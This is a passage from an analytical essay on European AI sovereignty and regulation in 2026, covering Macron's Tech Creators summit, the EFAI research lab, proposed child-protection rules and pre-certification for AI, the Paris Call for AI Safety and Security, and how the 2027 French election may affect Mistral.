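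The cut gives little support to Macron's argument that regulation drives production away. No European rule caused it, and a lighter AI Act would not have prevented it. Lighter rules could have helped only indirectly, by making it easier for a European developer to build an adequate substitute. AFP's judgement of Mistral suggests that no European substitute was as good as the models Europe lost.

Customers also had ways to protect themselves without a European model. AFP described a loss of access to one company's best models, so customers could keep a second supplier in reserve, though another American supplier would be subject to the same government. They could also download an open model, which no government can remotely withdraw once it is on their own machines. However, the best open models are Chinese, and a bank or an army may not want to rely on them.

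### The Tech Creators summit

On 2 December 2026, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a meeting at the presidential palace with Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens (Élysée, *Sommet des Tech Creators*, 2026). European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said there that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where it was most dependent.

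Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* listed the plans. Mistral and ASML will develop European computing capacity for advanced models. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. Mistral will work with Airbus on low-emission aircraft, and with BMW and Siemens on models for designing vehicles and simulating safety tests. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

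The choice of projects is closer to the AI Commission's advice to specialise than most of what France did in 2024 and 2025. European companies have their own customers, engineers and data in aircraft and industrial machinery. However, a chip designed in Europe may be made elsewhere, and the announcement did not promise a European rival to Nvidia.

The Élysée, which organised the event, expects the eight companies' projects to add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030 to 2035. That upper limit is about 0.8% of the EU's economy, which is a lot to expect from projects that have only just begun.

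Seven countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, also launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes its work as too long-term for venture capital and too demanding in computing power for universities. EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. Governments plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, equivalent to running about 11,400 of them without a break. That is generous for academic research but far too little to compete with the largest American companies in training models. EFAI's stated aim of looking beyond large language models therefore makes sense, although such research may produce nothing useful for years.

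The European Commission is also preparing an investment fund for technological sovereignty, which could supply some of the growth capital that the AI Commission and Cédric O both found missing.

### Did Macron change his mind?

In November 2026 Macron asked for new restrictions on AI. "Just because it's AI doesn't mean it should be the Wild West", he told the newspaper *Les Echos*, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children*. He wanted to ban uses that endanger children's mental health, which fits his 2023 position.

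His other proposals fit less well. Macron said that companies would accept "pre-audit and pre-certification", with a review of their models before children could use them. This would mean examining a model before anyone had misused it, the kind of rule Mensch had opposed in 2023. Macron could defend the review as a rule about one use, products for children, although children use the same chatbots as adults. EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026) reported that a French expert panel went further and recommended checks on all consumer generative AI before it reaches the market.

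Prior certification would also be stricter than the part of the AI Act that France fought, which does not require developers to seek permission before releasing a model.

Macron gave his strongest support for regulation when he said that France was creating "the beginnings of frontier AI regulation", meaning rules for the most capable models. He named democratic security and major national security issues among the dangers. He has changed his position on this point, since rules that single out models for their capabilities resemble the stricter tier that France, Germany and Italy tried to remove in November 2023.

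Macron's views on how to regulate have changed less. Under the child-protection charter, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic agree to independent evaluations and to provide access to data from their models. The Élysée hopes the charter will inform later laws. This approach resembles the codes of conduct that the three governments had proposed in 2023. Macron also said he would push the Americans, Canadians and others to adopt the same rules, which would address his old complaint that Europe was regulating alone.

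So far few have joined him. On 9 November, about 50 leaders, officials and executives discussed the security risks of AI by videoconference, and Macron concluded that "the diagnosis is shared". Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that day. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the text does little to address Macron's old complaint.

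### The 2027 election

Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term in April 2027, and AFP reported in November that Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, was leading the polls. At a conference in California that month, the moderator called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's" and asked Mensch how it would fare under Le Pen. Mensch denied the description and said Macron had helped Mistral much as the American president promotes American technology. He said he expected European support to continue whoever won. He had met some of the candidates and found many were "not technical".

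Mensch has an obvious interest in sounding confident, and his confidence is not a commitment from any candidate. Valentin's question offers some support for that confidence. Valentin, who belongs to the Union des droites pour la République, a party allied with Le Pen's, attacked the government for leaving France too dependent on American cloud companies and foreign investors, but he did not object to the goal of sovereignty. A government that shared his view might keep the policy and demand more from it, though he did not say how much public money he would spend.
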